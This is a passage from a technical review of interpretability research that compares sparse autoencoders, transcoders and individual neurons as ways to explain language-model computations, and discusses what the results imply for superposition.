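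The directions in this data were random and the features independent, unlike in a language model. Korznikov and colleagues argue that correlated features would make the task even harder. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found a similar failure when they compared SAE directions with known ones in their own artificial data.

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues built dictionaries that could learn only part of what a normal SAE learns. They trained three such baselines, mainly on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

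- In the first, the decoder directions are random and never change.
- In the second, the encoder weights are random and never change, so training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.
- In the third, the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

If the usual tests measure whether a dictionary has learned the model's features, these baselines should do much worse than a fully trained SAE. The table shows the main comparisons.

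| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of latents | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The interpretability score is the accuracy of predictions based on a latent's description, so guessing gives 0.5. The editing test replaces the latents at one word, such as "Paris", with those from another, such as "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, but leaves its answer for which language people speak there as French.

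"Partly random" needs some care, because the 0.79 and the 0.73 come from the third baseline, which is less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that point:

d = 0.8 × (random start) + 0.6 × (learned part)

Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.6 leaves a lot of room to learn. The fully frozen baselines did worse on some tests, explaining about 60% of the variance and scoring 0.57 to 0.63 on editing. Only about 30% of the latents with frozen encoders scored above 0.7 for interpretability. On probing with one latent, however, a completely random decoder matched the trained SAE at one setting, where both scored 0.70. The random decoder's encoder was still trained, but the decoder directions contributed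 nothing to that score.

Shi and colleagues add that other tests do separate trained dictionaries from these baselines. When a probe can use five latents instead of one, the gap widens to between 3% and 8% of the trained dictionary's score. Makelov and others (2025) tested whether editing a few latents could change which name GPT-2 Small predicts in the Mary-and-John sentences, and on that test a frozen random decoder did markedly worse than trained ones. Training clearly teaches a dictionary something, but Korznikov and colleagues show that a good score on the standard tests doesn't establish that it learned the model's features. They present their work as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment of SAEs.

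Chanin (2026) revealed another problem with the tests by scoring a dictionary that contained 4,096 true features of an artificial data set and returned their exact values. This ideal dictionary ranked below 11 of 35 trained ones on a test that removes latents to see whether they isolate a concept.

### Circuits made of neurons

Evidence from circuits had favoured SAEs over neurons. Marks and others (2025) needed about 100 SAE latents to account for most of a small Pythia model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement, but about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it.

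Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that such comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage in two ways. The first is that earlier work had treated the outputs of the MLP block, after multiplication by W_out, as the neurons, instead of the activations inside the block, although only the activations form a privileged basis. Suppose a single neuron decides whether a verb should be plural, and it writes along the direction (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). With an activation of 2, its output is (1, 1, 1, 1). A circuit needs one unit to represent this if it is built from activations, but four if it is built from output coordinates, and thousands in a model with thousands of dimensions.

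Arora and colleagues tested both choices on the same agreement task in Llama 3.1 8B, with incomplete sentences such as "The parents" or "The athlete that the managers like". They ranked the units by importance, kept the top k and set all others to their average activation. With m for how strongly the model prefers the right verb form, they measured

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

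where "nothing" means that every unit is at its average. If the preference is 4 in the whole model, 0 with nothing and 3.6 with the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.9. They also removed only the circuit and checked that the preference disappeared. Circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of MLP outputs.

The second disadvantage was the method for ranking units. Testing each unit by removing it would take too many runs, so researchers estimate its importance from gradients. A common method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over a series of steps between two inputs, which is slow and can be inaccurate in deep models. Arora and colleagues use a method called RelP instead:

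importance of v = (v(x) − v(x′)) × (slope of m with respect to v)

Here x′ is the sentence with the subject's number changed, such as "The parent" for "The parents". The slope comes from a copy of the model in which every nonlinear step is made linear for the given input. The copy holds the attention weights and normalisation scaling factors at their current values, and it treats the MLP's nonlinear function the same way.

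The SiLU function in Llama's MLP blocks shows why this helps. It is defined as SiLU(z) = z · s(z), where s is the logistic function. At z = 2, s(z) is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The ordinary slope there is 1.09, so input times slope gives 2.18, which is more than the output. If s(z) is held fixed at 0.88, the slope is 0.88 and the product is exactly 1.76. For a product of two quantities, such as 3 × 2 = 6, input times slope is 6 for each factor and 12 in total, so RelP halves both. With these rules, the importance scores in each layer add up to the same total as those in the next, and one backward pass is enough to compute them. The final tests of the circuits use the original model, not the simplified copy.

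With RelP, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect scores on the agreement task, and circuits made of neurons were as sparse as those made of SAE latents. Results on two Gemma models were similar. Neuron circuits also have no unexplained remainder, unlike SAE circuits.

Arora and colleagues then repeated a well-known case study that had relied on transcoders. The model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, so it has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The method found 257 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Amplifying or suppressing five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. For example, the model named the capital of another state when the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group. Across 50 such questions,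 changing a single neuron usually changed the answer from the capital to the state.

The case study shows that neurons can support an explanation at level 5, at least on short prompts of a known type. But choosing 23 of the 257 neurons by their descriptions leaves out most of the circuit. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Even in a small circuit, a neuron can have more than one meaning. If a neuron responds to both Texas and an unrelated topic, it can appear in two small circuits, and someone who studies only one of them will not notice the neuron's other meaning.

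### Transcoder latents that copy neurons

If neurons work this well, they may account for part of transcoders' success. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares neurons and transcoder latents unit by unit and finds that many of the latents are close copies of single neurons.

In most recent models, a neuron's activation is a product, a = σ(g) · u, where g and u are two weighted sums of the input. When g is large, σ(g) is close to g, so the activation is roughly

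g · u = ¼(g + u)² − ¼(g − u)²

The neuron's activation is strongly positive when g + u is large and strongly negative when g − u is large (with g positive in both cases). Each neuron therefore has two input directions, one for each sign, and Shabalin and Piotrowski treat it as two units. They call a transcoder latent a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both match the same neuron with cosine similarities above a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7.

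In 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, such copies made up a minority of the latents but about half of all latent activity in late layers. In the Gemma 3 family, the late-layer share rose from 58% in the smallest model to 83% in the largest. Copies were much rarer in early layers. Some copies matter for behaviour. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons. When Shabalin and Piotrowski removed the contributions of the latents that match those neurons, accuracy fell from 94.3% to 30.6%.

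The remaining latents are harder to connect to the model. The researchers tested whether a transcoder computes its output the same way as the MLP block by comparing the Jacobians of the two, which are tables of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. On Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3 for a whole transcoder, the same for its neuron features alone, and only about 0.05 for all the other latents. By this measure, the other latents help reproduce the block's output without computing it the way the block does.

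Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. The table shows how many latents recurred in the second run, for one layer of Gemma 3 4B.

| Latents in the transcoder | Recurring latents | Recurring neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 (78%) |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 (74%) |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 (67%) |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 (62%) |
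| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 (48%) |

They conclude that most stable latents are neuron features, and note that a million latents yield only about as many stable ones as the 20,480 units obtained by counting each of the layer's neurons once per sign. But the last column falls steadily, and in the largest transcoder about 11,500 stable latents do not match any neuron. These are the best candidates for features that neurons miss, and nobody has examined them in detail. Neuron features accounted for only 13% to 25% of activity in these transcoders, so their importance depends heavily on how the transcoder was trained.

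Direct comparisons of neurons and recovered features gave mixed results. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each layer and added a learned linear correction. The resulting model stayed closer to the original's predictions than one built from transcoders, but reproduced the MLP's output less accurately. They trained the correction partly to match the original's predictions, which favours the neurons in that test. On the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues, neurons matched or beat all eight transcoders tested. Neurons scored about as well as latents on interpretability when the examples came from their strongest activations, but clearly worse when the examples covered the full range of activations.

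Transcoders had one clear advantage over neurons, in detecting two-word phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 phrases from web text and found the latent and the neuron that best detected each. They then checked whether the text that activated each unit most strongly contained the phrase. It did for 75.6% of the latents and almost none of the neurons, even though the neurons had an average AUROC of 0.988. The neurons had separated the phrase from the other test sentences but responded more strongly to something else, like the Pythia neuron for "prime factors" whose top examples were fragments of German words.

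When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in one layer are active, and each also responds to unrelated things. The transcoder has latents that combine two to four neurons and respond only to red. A method for separating overlapping features should produce latents like these, but this is a single example.

### Is this evidence against superposition?

The weak results of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) provide little evidence about whether models use superposition. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, 3,200 features share 100 dimensions by construction, and most of the SAEs failed to find them. Since SAEs can miss overlap that is known to exist, their failure on a language model can't show that overlap is absent.

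A circuit of neurons can be small even if its neurons are shared between features. The three Pythia neurons that jointly identify "social security" would make a very small circuit for that phrase, and each also responds to other things. The success of neurons is therefore compatible with superposition, though it looks like a stronger objection because superposition was the main reason to abandon neurons.

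Even if each neuron had only one meaning, representations would still overlap in the residual stream. A block has more neurons than the stream has dimensions, so the directions they write along could not all be perpendicular. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each neuron as two units, one for its positive activations and one for its negative activations. If these do represent unrelated features, the neuron is storing two features in one number, which is the smallest example of superposition.

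The neuron results show that superposition is only a partial obstacle in practice. For common features in the later layers of current models, and for strong activations, neurons often work as well as a learned dictionary, and they require no dictionary training and leave no unexplained remainder. They remain a poor guide to rare and specific features, to weak activations and probably to early layers. This is roughly what one would expect if a model gives frequently used features their own neurons and lets rare features, such as two-word phrases, share neurons.

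If this explanation is right, phrases should get their own neurons more often in a model with more neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski report one such case in Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons than a dense model but uses only some of them for each token. Its best neuron's top example contained the phrase 20.1% of the time, compared with almost never in the dense models.
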